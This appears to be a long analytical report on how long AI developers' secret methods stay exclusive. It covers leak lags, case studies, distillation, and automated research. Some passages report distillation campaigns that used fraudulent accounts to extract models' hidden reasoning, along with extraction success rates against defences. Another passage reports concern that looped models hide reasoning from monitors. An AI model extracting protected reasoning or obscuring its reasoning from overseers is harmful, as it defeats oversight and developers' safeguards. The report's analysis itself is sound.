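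Multiplying the field's yearly rates for training and inference can also count the same progress twice. By a common rule of thumb, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute. A method that needs only a quarter of the training compute for the same ability may therefore also produce a model half as large, which costs half as much to run. The fall in benchmark prices includes that saving, although it came from better training. A single developer still benefits from both effects. If it split its compute evenly between training and running models, a secret that cut training compute to a quarter and halved the compute needed to run the model would be worth 2.7x as much compute overall.

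The 1.6x figure also holds only if the developer keeps the same mix of work as before. The developer can instead move the freed chips to whatever is most useful, including more inference, which now needs fewer chips for the same output. The table shows some choices after a 4x gain in inference, starting from an even split.

| Choice | Training work | Inference work |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same mix of work | 1.6x | 1.6x |
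| Keep inference work constant and move the freed chips to training | 1.75x | 1x |
| Keep half the chips on each | 1x | 4x |
| Move half of the training chips to inference | 0.5x | 6x |

How much the developer gains from shifting chips depends on how well inference can replace training. If longer thinking or more AI researchers could do most of what a larger training run does, the 4x gain would be worth nearly 4x overall. If the developer is short of compute for experiments, it would do better to use the freed chips for those. With 1.75 times as much research compute, for example, it would find new methods about 29% faster by Greenblatt's equation (1.75^0.45), as long as its inference advantage lasted.

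## How quickly have new methods reached rivals?

The value of a private advantage depends on how long it lasts. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published one of the first systematic studies of how fast technical information leaks to rival firms. He collected data from a random sample of 100 American firms with heavy research spending in thirteen manufacturing industries. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year of its development, they knew in some detail what it was and how it worked.

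But knowing about a method is different from using it. In an earlier study of 48 product innovations, Mansfield and two colleagues found that rivals imitated about 60% of the patented ones within four years. A patent publishes a method while restricting its use, so this figure is a poor guide to how quickly rivals imitate secret methods.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, found even longer lags by measuring how long firms took to cite one another's work. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A firm usually does and publishes its own research before its citation appears, so the citation comes well after the firm learned of the idea. A rival's first effective use of a method probably falls between the leak Mansfield measured and the citation.

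One reason to expect shorter lags in AI is that a developer can try a better training method on chips it already has, whereas a manufacturer that learns of a better chemical process may have to build a plant before it can benefit.

### Six cases from AI

No comparable survey of AI developers seems to exist, so the evidence is individual cases. Each lag in the table runs from the first public sign of a method to a well-known use by another group. A lesser-known group may have used the method sooner, so the lags for the published methods are upper limits.

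| Method | First private use | First public sign | Early use by others | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google) | Before June 2017 | Paper, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | By summer 2020 | Contest results, November 2020 | Near-reproduction by academics, mid-2021 | About 7 months |
| Chinchilla data rule (DeepMind) | Before March 2022 | Paper, March 2022 | Meta's first Llama, February 2023 | 11 months |
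| Multi-head latent attention (DeepSeek) | Before May 2024 | Paper and model, May 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
| Reasoning model (OpenAI's o1) | Perhaps late 2023 | Release, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Recurrent depth (OpenAI's Astra) | Unknown | Press report, September 2026 | SenseTime and Z.ai, November 2026 | Under 3 months |

The methods that their inventors published took longer to spread than the ones they tried to keep secret, mostly because the spread is timed from different stages of development. The Transformer paper was about translation, and other people still had to find out how useful the design would be in a large general-purpose language model. OpenAI had already done that kind of work before it released o1, and the release showed everyone that the method was worth copying.

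The published cases also show that a lag can occur without secrecy. Anyone could read the Chinchilla paper in March 2022, but a developer still had to collect more data, plan a new training run and wait for it to finish. Some of the lag in the other cases must have the same cause, so a leader would have kept that part of its advantage even if it had published everything.

### AlphaFold 2 and the reasoning models

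AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. DeepMind demonstrated its performance at a contest in 2020, months before publishing the full method. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, in that once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put much more effort into doing it themselves.

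OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Several other developers released reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let developers see its complete raw reasoning. 智东西's *突发：OpenAI Astra模型被曝安全风险* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, credits this with starting an industry-wide trend toward openness.

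R1 also seems to have needed much less compute than o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

Nearly all of the compute in both estimates went into the underlying models, before either developer had trained them to reason. Neither estimate isolates the compute used for the reasoning method, so they don't show that DeepSeek could teach a model to reason with a tenth of OpenAI's compute. The ratio mainly compares GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, which came out about seven months later. If software improved threefold a year, progress shared by everyone would explain a factor of 1.9 over those months, and at tenfold a year it would explain 3.8.

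Four months is also the shortest reasonable estimate of the lag in this case. Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q*, which later reports treated as a forerunner of o1. If OpenAI already had an effective version then, R1 came 14 months later. The actual lag was probably somewhere in between, since an early prototype may have been of little practical use. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a general lag of 14 months would give the leader a 3.6x efficiency advantage, compared with 1.4x for a lag of four months.

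Followers that copied the leaders still had to find out what works. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) spend a lot on compute for experiments, and they would need to spend less if they could simply copy the leaders' finished recipes.

### Recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra

The most recent case, recurrent depth, is the best documented, but it does not clearly show a secret getting out. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, each token passes through some of the same layers more than once, so the model does more calculation per token without more parameters in memory.

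The idea of running a model's layers more than once was public long before OpenAI used it. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) traces it to the Universal Transformer of 2018. According to 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a 2025 Google paper found that a model with k layers, looped L times, came close to an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. The same article describes an experiment in which researchers looped the core of a model with 3.5 billion parameters until it performed like one with 50 billion. By early September 2026 there was also a small open-weight model of this kind, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* includes in its history.

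Outsiders didn't know whether the method was worth using in a leading model. They had good reason to doubt it, because looped models trained from scratch had tended to do worse than ordinary models with the same training budget.

About two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make its reasoning less visible. 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026), which summarises a note by the Chinese broker Huatai Securities, dates the report to 1 September. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used the technique in only part of the model, and that it reduced the computing power needed to answer a prompt.

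OpenAI itself then revealed a little more. To calm fears that nobody would be able to monitor the model's reasoning, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of calculation in its most advanced models, including Astra, was at most about twice that of GPT-4. He promised more details later. A rival could take that figure as a rough limit on how far OpenAI had gone.

OpenAI must have been using the method for some time before then. Just before the release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said Astra's training had finished long ago, 智东西 reported. He gave no date, so we know only that the lag from first private use is more than three months.

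Other developers moved quickly:

- Z.ai had already made greater depth a priority and completed first experiments, according to the broker's note, which appeared on 10 September.
- SenseTime, another Chinese company, released the weights and code of a looped model on 17 November. TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026) reports that it has 32 layers and runs the middle ones twice, for 56 layers' worth of computation.
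- On 23 November Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a looped flagship model with 750 billion parameters.
- On 4 December Titus (2026), in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, described an add-on of just 22.8 megabytes that loops 16 layers of an existing open model. It raised the model's score on a coding test from 48.3% to 66.7%.

Z.ai's experiments probably began before the leak, and SenseTime could have started from public papers as well. The report may only have led them to go ahead, or to announce what they were already building. The interval of less than twelve weeks may therefore not show how long the secret lasted after the leak.

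Much of the engineering still had to be worked out after the method's name was widely known. Maier describes three problems that Z.ai had to solve for GLM-5.4. When the second pass overwrote the results of the first, the numbers inside the model grew until later layers received inputs unlike any in their training. Z.ai added a gate that controls how much each pass can change. A simple loop would also have doubled the attention cache, so the second pass reuses entries from the first and keeps only a short window of its own. Finally, the model has to select which earlier tokens to attend to, and Z.ai found that one selection could be used for both passes. Z.ai has published these solutions, so the next developer can skip much of the work.

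In a test with 30-billion-parameter models, looping raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 47.6% to 56.3%, while using about 10% more total training compute. For its flagship, GLM-5.4, Z.ai has published no benchmark scores, only a chart in which the model wins 51.1% of comparisons with its predecessor and loses 23.1%. The company says GLM-5.4 is comparable to models three or four times its size. Until it publishes scores or the weights, it's hard to say whether Z.ai has made an effective copy of whatever OpenAI did or was only quick to announce one.

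Z.ai could move fast partly because it converted its existing GLM-5 base model with further training instead of training a new model from scratch. Methods that a developer can add to a finished model should spread faster than ones that require a new training run, for which Epoch AI argues a follower needs perhaps three months.

Rivals may also have known about recurrent depth and chosen not to use it. Companies monitor models partly by reading their reasoning, and a model that does more calculation inside its layers could put less of that reasoning into words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies would probably follow and go further. If rivals had been holding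 back for safety reasons, the lag was due partly to their restraint and not only to secrecy.

It is also unclear how large OpenAI's advantage was. One developer quoted by 智东西 estimated that a looped model with 10 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 13.8 trillion. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, called Astra the best model he had used, but noted that it was not far ahead of its competitors on an independent index of coding ability. It was strongest at operating ordinary computer programs, which he linked to reports that OpenAI had bought tens of thousands of Macs for reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't separate the effect of looping from that of such training.

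### Being behind in ability and being behind in methods

Much of the public discussion of leads concerns how many months one group's models trail another's. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on work from 2024 and 2025, that cheaper open models often match expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. The 2026 figures given earlier for Chinese models range from three to nine months. Epoch AI found that the lag of open models had stayed roughly constant. But Tang Jie, chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between the United States and China may be widening.

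These are capability lags. A follower can trail in ability because it has older methods, but also because it has less compute. Rearranging the formula used earlier to compare American and Chinese developers separates the two. If the leader has R times as much training compute as the follower, its compute grows by a factor of h each year and its software by a factor of g, and the follower's models are as good as the leader's were T years ago, then the method lag in years is

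L = (T × ln(h × g) − ln R) / ln g

The table shows the result for a capability lag of eight months, with the leader's compute growing 2.6-fold a year.

| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Method lag at 3x software progress | Method lag at 10x software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15 months | 11 months |
| 2x | 7 months | 8 months |
| 3x | 3 months | 6 months |
| 8x | Follower 8 months ahead | Under 1 month |

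In the first row, the method lag is longer than the capability lag because the leader had less compute eight months ago than it has today. A follower with as much compute as the leader has today can match the leader's model from eight months ago with methods that are older still. So when the capability lag is eight months, the method lag could be almost twice as long or zero, depending on compute.

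Training and release dates distort the comparison further. A new model reflects choices its developer made months earlier, and a leader may hold back a finished model for a while, as OpenAI did with Astra. If the leader waits three months to release its model and the follower releases its own immediately, a public lag of eight months means the follower finished its model eleven months after the leader did.

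Distillation, by contrast, can make the formula understate how far behind a follower's methods are. A follower that trains on the leader's outputs gains some of the leader's ability without learning how the leader produced it.

### The secrets nobody has heard about

All six methods in the first table are there because somebody disclosed them. The table can't include a method that a company has used for three years without anyone outside noticing, so its lags probably understate how long methods stay secret in general.

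Measuring lags only from methods that have already leaked could understate a leader's private advantage. Suppose, for example, that half of a leader's progress, on a log scale, reaches rivals after six months and the other half after three years. Someone who checks the leader's newest methods a year after it first used them will find only the leaks that took six months. If progress is threefold a year, a six-month lag implies a private advantage of 1.7x. But the average lag is actually 21 months, which implies an advantage of about 7x. A developer with an eighth of the world's chips would need that advantage to match everyone else combined.

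This problem affects Mansfield's study less because he started from a sample of firms rather than a list of known leaks, so he could count information that had never reached the newspapers. His averages also fall between the fastest AI cases and the long lags that the argument for secret efficiency depends on. But manufacturing firms in the 1980s differ so much from AI laboratories in 2026 that his averages only mildly support a lag of about a year.

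The bias is probably worst for methods that save compute, which matter most here. Users could tell that o1 was different because it took longer to answer and solved problems that earlier models couldn't. A better optimizer or a more efficient way to spread a training run over many chips changes nothing that a customer can see. The many small multipliers of around 1.2x that Amodei described would leave hardly any public trace. Rivals may take longer to match a leader's hidden savings in compute than the recorded cases suggest, because those cases are mostly conspicuous new abilities and published designs.

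Against this, a method can stop being exclusive without leaking at all. Researchers at different companies read the same papers and run into the same obstacles, so they often try similar things. Suppose that each of five rivals has a 20% chance per year of finding a particular method, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them finds it within a year is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Each rival still has only a 20% chance, so a leader could lose its advantage over its nearest competitor quite soon while keeping it over most of the industry. The rivals' chances aren't independent, though. Several may find an idea at about the same time if it is already in the literature, as recurrent depth was, and perhaps none will if it depends on an unusual insight or an expensive experiment.

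Independent discovery also limits how many secrets can have stayed hidden for years. If a leader had a dozen large ones, its models should by now be far better than its compute and the public methods can explain. The comparisons between developers up to early 2025 found differences of low single-digit multiples among the biggest American companies. A leader could be hiding a larger advantage by holding back its best models. Rivals could also have equally valuable secrets, in which case the industry may be very secretive without giving any one company much of an advantage.

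Releasing a successful model makes it easier for rivals to discover the method behind it, as with AlphaFold 2 and o1. Even if rivals don't know the method, they learn that one exists, which helps them decide where to spend their experiment compute. The leader can avoid this by keeping the model for its own use, but it then gives up revenue it needs for chips.

A conspicuous method that produces a new ability seems to stay exclusive for a few months after release. For efficiency methods that outsiders can't see, the evidence is consistent with lags of a year or more but doesn't establish them.

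### What happens when progress stops being shared

Like Pilz and colleagues, the MIT group of Fogelson, Gundlach and others starts by assuming that every developer receives the same improvements, and then considers what happens if that assumption is false. They compare a leader that spends exponentially more on training compute with developers of "meek" models, who spend the same amount every year. Cheaper hardware and better methods benefit both, so the meek developers' effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly.

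Whether the follower catches up depends on how one measures ability. On a test with a maximum score, the gap first widens because the leader improves sooner, then disappears as both models approach 100%. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective training compute, and hardly any natural measure grows that slowly.

The same ability can fall on either side of this line. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the win rate against people no longer distinguishes a budget program from an expensive one. But if the two programs play each other, the stronger one can keep improving its results. Likewise, two models may become equally reliable at one-hour programming tasks while one of them can handle much longer tasks. Someone who cares about rare errors may still want the larger model when both score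 close to 100%. By the paper's estimate, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

If the leader keeps its improvements secret, the follower's effective compute grows more slowly. Suppose a follower with a fixed budget needs 100 times its present effective compute to reach some ability. Hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance, as in the earlier estimate from AI prices, and methods improve threefold a year. The follower would need about three years if it received all of the improvement in methods, about five if it received half (on a log scale), and almost thirteen if it had only the cheaper hardware.

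Fogelson and colleagues conclude that their result still holds in the long run, provided shared progress in methods doesn't fall to zero. By their own definitions, even that condition is stricter than necessary, because cheaper hardware alone keeps the follower's effective compute growing, so it would still catch up eventually on a test with a maximum score. But catching up in thirteen years instead of three would be little help to a competitor, and the leader may have moved on to other abilities by then.

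Fogelson and colleagues say that for abilities with a ceiling, export controls on chips delay a rival but don't stop it permanently. Keeping algorithms secret should have the same effect. In some contests a delay is enough, such as when a government gives a whole contract to the developer of the best model. They point out that the winner of such a contest may need only a tiny margin, which their distinction between kinds of measure can't capture.

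They also mention that some private improvements would remain an advantage after a leak, because they depend on one company's particular combination of models, chips and software for running agents. A rival could know exactly what the company did and still gain little, because its own systems are different. Such methods spread slowly even without much secrecy, although a rival can often find a counterpart that suits its own equipment.

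After sharing ends, the leader's private advantage stays constant as long as rivals remain a fixed number of months behind. If no new methods reached them and they discovered nothing themselves, the lag would grow by a month every month. But rivals do their own research. If their efficiency improved twofold a year while the leader's improved threefold, the advantage would grow by a factor of only 1.5 a year and take nearly five years to reach 7x.

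## Can rivals copy a model's abilities without learning its methods?

A leader can keep all its methods secret and still lose much of the advantage they gave it, because anyone who can use its model can collect the model's answers. A follower can then train its own model on those answers, which is called distillation. The follower gets part of the leader's ability for a fraction of what the leader paid, without learning how the leader got so much ability from its chips.

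### How distillation works

In the original version of distillation, published by Google researchers in 2015, a smaller "student" model learned to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gave to every possible output. Companies that sell access to a model don't show customers those probabilities, so a follower instead gives the teacher a large set of problems, discards the answers it can recognise as bad, and trains the student to predict the text of the rest.

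Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, described distillation as largely a way of making training data (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). It lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but nobody can steal a whole model with it. Developers also routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models this way.

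*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate the cost. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems with worked solutions. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so the whole set came to 4.3 billion. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on it once takes about

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

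which is a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself. The comparison flatters distillation, because it leaves out the training of the Qwen model, without which there would be nothing to fine-tune. It also leaves out the compute for writing the examples. But when a follower buys its examples from a leader, the leader's chips do the writing.

A private advantage in inference efficiency should mostly survive distillation, because customers see a model's output but not how the developer produced it with so little compute. Secret training methods are more vulnerable, because their value lies in the finished model's abilities, which rivals can try to copy from its output.

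### How large the gain is

The table shows how DeepSeek's Qwen student models scored on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
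| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The most useful comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distilled examples, and it did much worse on AIME than the other, which was trained only on distilled worked solutions.

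Epoch AI infers from the students' scores that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It also mistakenly says that the students had access to the teacher's full probabilities, when DeepSeek trained them on ordinary text. That makes the result more worrying for a leader, because a customer who could see a model's complete reasoning could train a student the same way.

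However, the gains depend heavily on the test. The smallest student beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on AIME but lost to it by 16 on GPQA, probably because science questions require a lot of knowledge and a small model can't store much. DeepSeek also started the 7-billion-parameter student from a Qwen model that already specialised in mathematics. A developer who wants a broadly capable model couldn't expect savings like those on MATH.

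Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B with about a sixth as many training tokens. An updated version beat Qwen on seven of 16 tests and lost on nine, including GPQA, where it scored 57.5% to Qwen's 67.3%. Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as the most that distillation could have contributed, because the institute also filtered its data carefully and improved its reinforcement learning.

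The bound looks generous for other reasons too. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the compute for two smaller models, for which the saving in tokens translates to a 6.7-fold saving in FLOP. But Qwen's small model was clearly better before post-training, scoring 67.2 against 54.6 on mathematics and 46.2 against 30.9 on code, so part of the saving came from training a weaker model.

The token count also omits the compute used to run the teacher models. Ettinger and colleagues used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, or 1.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.75 million to rent. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team also used millions of chip-hours to make synthetic data. The chips differed, so the hours aren't strictly comparable, but running the teachers may well have taken as much compute as training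 the student.

Epoch AI's last piece of evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models. Their speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some tests. From all its evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can narrow a compute gap several-fold, but not tenfold. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate, because none of the comparisons holds everything else fixed, and one measures tokens while another measures parameters.

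If distillation multiplies rivals' effective compute by d, a private efficiency advantage of m shrinks to m/d. A developer with an eighth of the world's chips and a sevenfold advantage would have 50% of the world's effective compute. If every rival gained even threefold by distilling that developer's models, the developer's advantage would fall to 2.3x and its share to 25%.

That calculation wrongly treats d as an ordinary multiplier. In fact, d measures how much compute distillation saves a follower in approaching an existing model, and it should shrink towards 1 as the follower's model nears the leader's. If the leader's secret method then produces a better model, the follower has to distil again. The leader keeps its advantage in making the next model, but has less time to profit from each one.

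### What the follower still has to do

Reinforcement learning is the main step a follower can't skip. Lambert points out that the rollouts have to come from the model being trained rather than another model. A follower therefore still needs its own chips, practice tasks and reliable ways to grade answers.

Beren Millidge thinks people greatly exaggerate how much distillation helps. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he argues that distilled examples only get a model started on a type of problem, and that the large improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning. A developer can even start without distilled examples, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, an early version of R1, although the result was less polished. Millidge's own company, Zyphra, distils because it costs much less than paying human experts to write solutions.

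Experiments from early 2025 are stronger evidence against this view than Millidge acknowledges. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning brought out only abilities that the underlying model already had, while a student model distilled from R1 learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher. If that holds in general, the quality of the starting model also determines how far reinforcement learning can go. But developers now use far more reinforcement learning than those researchers did, and DeepSeek thought that further advances might require both stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

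In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. It is probably most useful for getting started in a new area, such as a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. Even there, the follower needs good problems, which are often harder to get than the answers. Training on a particular teacher model's outputs can also unexpectedly make the student model worse.

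There is also a limit to how small the student can be. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. It suspects that developers tune distilled models for well-known benchmarks, which would make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

### Accusations and defences in 2026

The public dispute escalated sharply in February, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all with high confidence. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools and reasoning in agents. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and says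 MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Lambert estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, they would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million, at most about 3% of what MiniMax alone spent on research compute in a year. Lambert notes that paying for a leader's outputs is one of the few ways a company that has money but can't buy enough chips can get more compute.

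DeepSeek's share is harder to interpret. Lambert thinks it will probably have a negligible effect on the company's next model. If each exchange again averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to train its own student models. That would be enough for a serious experiment but tiny for a flagship model. Anthropic also says some of the exchanges were for grading and for handling politically sensitive questions.

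In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) concludes from the same figures that distillation may not explain much of a company's success, because DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three and is still among China's strongest developers. Sokhansanj also cites Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's. If Musk is right, a leader also has to worry about its American competitors, which have far more chips than Chinese developers for using what they collect.

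Toner thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but doubted that distillation was the only or even the main reason they kept up. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, attributes distillation to a shortage of good data. The three accused companies are independent, whereas laboratories inside firms like Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from the parent company's other businesses. If this explanation is right, cutting off access to American models would set the independent companies back only until Chinese suppliers could provide the data they lack.

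OpenAI made its own accusation at the end of September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, beginning in early July, to obtain the hidden reasoning of its models. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all of the activity was related. The company published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give any, citing security.

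At the campaign's height, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, which is small by the standards of Anthropic's report. OpenAI said it had stopped the operation by 28 July. But hidden reasoning is probably worth more per token than ordinary answers. That same month, Sokhansanj had written that there was no evidence of distillers getting full private reasoning.

The companies then reported large improvements in their defences. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence of a 90% to 99% cut in the data distillers collected. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) expresses the same range as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. But a company can count only the collection it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller.

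Even a large reduction may leave enough tokens to be useful. If the 150 to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate fell by 90%, 15 to 40 billion would remain, several times what DeepSeek needed for its student models. After a 99% cut, 1.5 to 4 billion would remain. These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic hasn't said that the February volumes are its baseline, but they show why the quality of the leaked tokens could matter more than the quantity.

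In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* focused on that quality. In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. An automatically generated summary, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), adds that the success rate for reasoning in the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that OpenAI was banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. At 0.2%, a distiller would need 270 times as many attempts to get the same material, unless it found a better approach than those OpenAI tested.

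OpenAI also tested whether hiding a model's exact reasoning makes a difference. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) finds that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the rival trains its model further. A serious competitor would do much more reinforcement learning than OpenAI gave its students, so it's unclear how much of the advantage from exact reasoning would last.

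### Selling access or keeping the model private

A leader could end most of this by not selling its best model, but the sales pay for chips. Suppose that customers' payments, after covering the cost of serving them, fund a fraction f of the compute that the leader uses for research and training. If the leader sells access, distillation divides its private advantage by d. If it keeps the model to itself, it retains the full advantage but only 1 − f of that compute. On this simple view, keeping the model private leaves it further ahead only if

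1 − f > 1/d

If distillation gives rivals a 3x gain, the leader should withhold the model when sales fund less than two thirds of its research and training. Better defences strengthen the case for selling. If they reduce the gain to 1.5x, the leader should withhold the model only when sales fund less than a third of its research and training.

The formula overstates the benefit of secrecy in two ways. Investors provide much of the money for chips and may give less to a company without customers. Rivals can also distil another company's model, so withholding a model protects only the abilities that no product on the market has yet.

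Most practical options lie in between, such as restricting the leader's best model to selected customers or offering it only inside the leader's own applications. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling direct access to developers, because those sales are too central to its business. Hiding a model's reasoning protects the model without giving up sales, but O'Shei objects that customers pay for that reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. Toner warns that measures against distillers are also likely to block some legitimate customers.

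A leader can also keep its largest model private and sell a smaller one distilled from it. Lambert says that leading companies already use internal models to make synthetic data. Withholding the largest model gives only limited protection, because the strongest model often isn't the best teacher for another model, and a rival may learn almost as much from the one on sale.

The choice of whether to release a model is hardest for a developer with a modest share of the world's chips. It needs the revenue to buy more chips, but if rivals copy the abilities its secret methods produced, it has no advantage in chips to keep it ahead. It would give up less by withholding a model if the model were mainly useful for the developer's own research.

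## Could automated research widen the gap faster than rivals close it?

A model that is good at AI research may be worth more to its developer than customers would pay for it, because it can help find the next efficiency gain. Leading developers already use AI agents to write code, run experiments and monitor training runs. If these agents speed up the leader's research, the leader's private advantage grows even if its secrets leak as quickly as before.

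### Faster progress with the same lag

If software efficiency improves threefold a year and rivals are six months behind, the leader's private advantage is 3^0.5, or about 1.7x. If automation triples the leader's pace, one year brings what used to take three, a gain of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27x. If rivals are still six months behind, those six months now contain eighteen months of progress at the old pace, and the advantage rises to 27^0.5, or about 5.2x.

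Making progress k times as fast raises the private advantage to the power k. The table starts from progress of 3x a year and again assumes that the developer has 12.5% of the world's chips.

| Pace of software progress | Rate per year | Private advantage, 3-month lag | Private advantage, 6-month lag | Effective share, 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 3x | 1.3x | 1.7x | 20% |
| 2 times as fast | 9x | 1.7x | 3x | 30% |
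| 3 times as fast | 27x | 2.3x | 5.2x | 43% |
| 5 times as fast | 243x | 3.9x | 15.6x | 69% |

With a six-month lag, the developer's software would need to improve 49x a year to match everyone else combined, which is about 3.5 times as fast as before automation. If software was already improving 10x a year before automation, 1.7 times as fast would be enough.

The gap takes six months to reach its full size, because until then rivals are still receiving methods from before the speed-up. It widens to 3x after three months and 5.2x after six, then stays there as long as the pace and the lag don't change.

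### When rivals automate too, or progress slows

All of this assumes that rivals only copy. If they also automate their own research, the result depends on how long the leader had automation to itself. Suppose two developers start level, nothing leaks, and automation raises each one's efficiency growth from 3x a year to 27x a year, but one automates six months earlier. In those six months its efficiency rises 5.2-fold and the other's 1.7-fold, which leaves a 3x gap that persists once both are improving at 27x a year. A head start of a full year would make the gap 9x. A 3x gain that took a year at the old pace takes four months at the new one, however, so a rival with a 3x gap is only four months behind.

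A long head start may be hard to get, because a developer that sells its agents lets its rivals automate their research too. Its head start lasts only while its internal agents are much better than the ones on the market.

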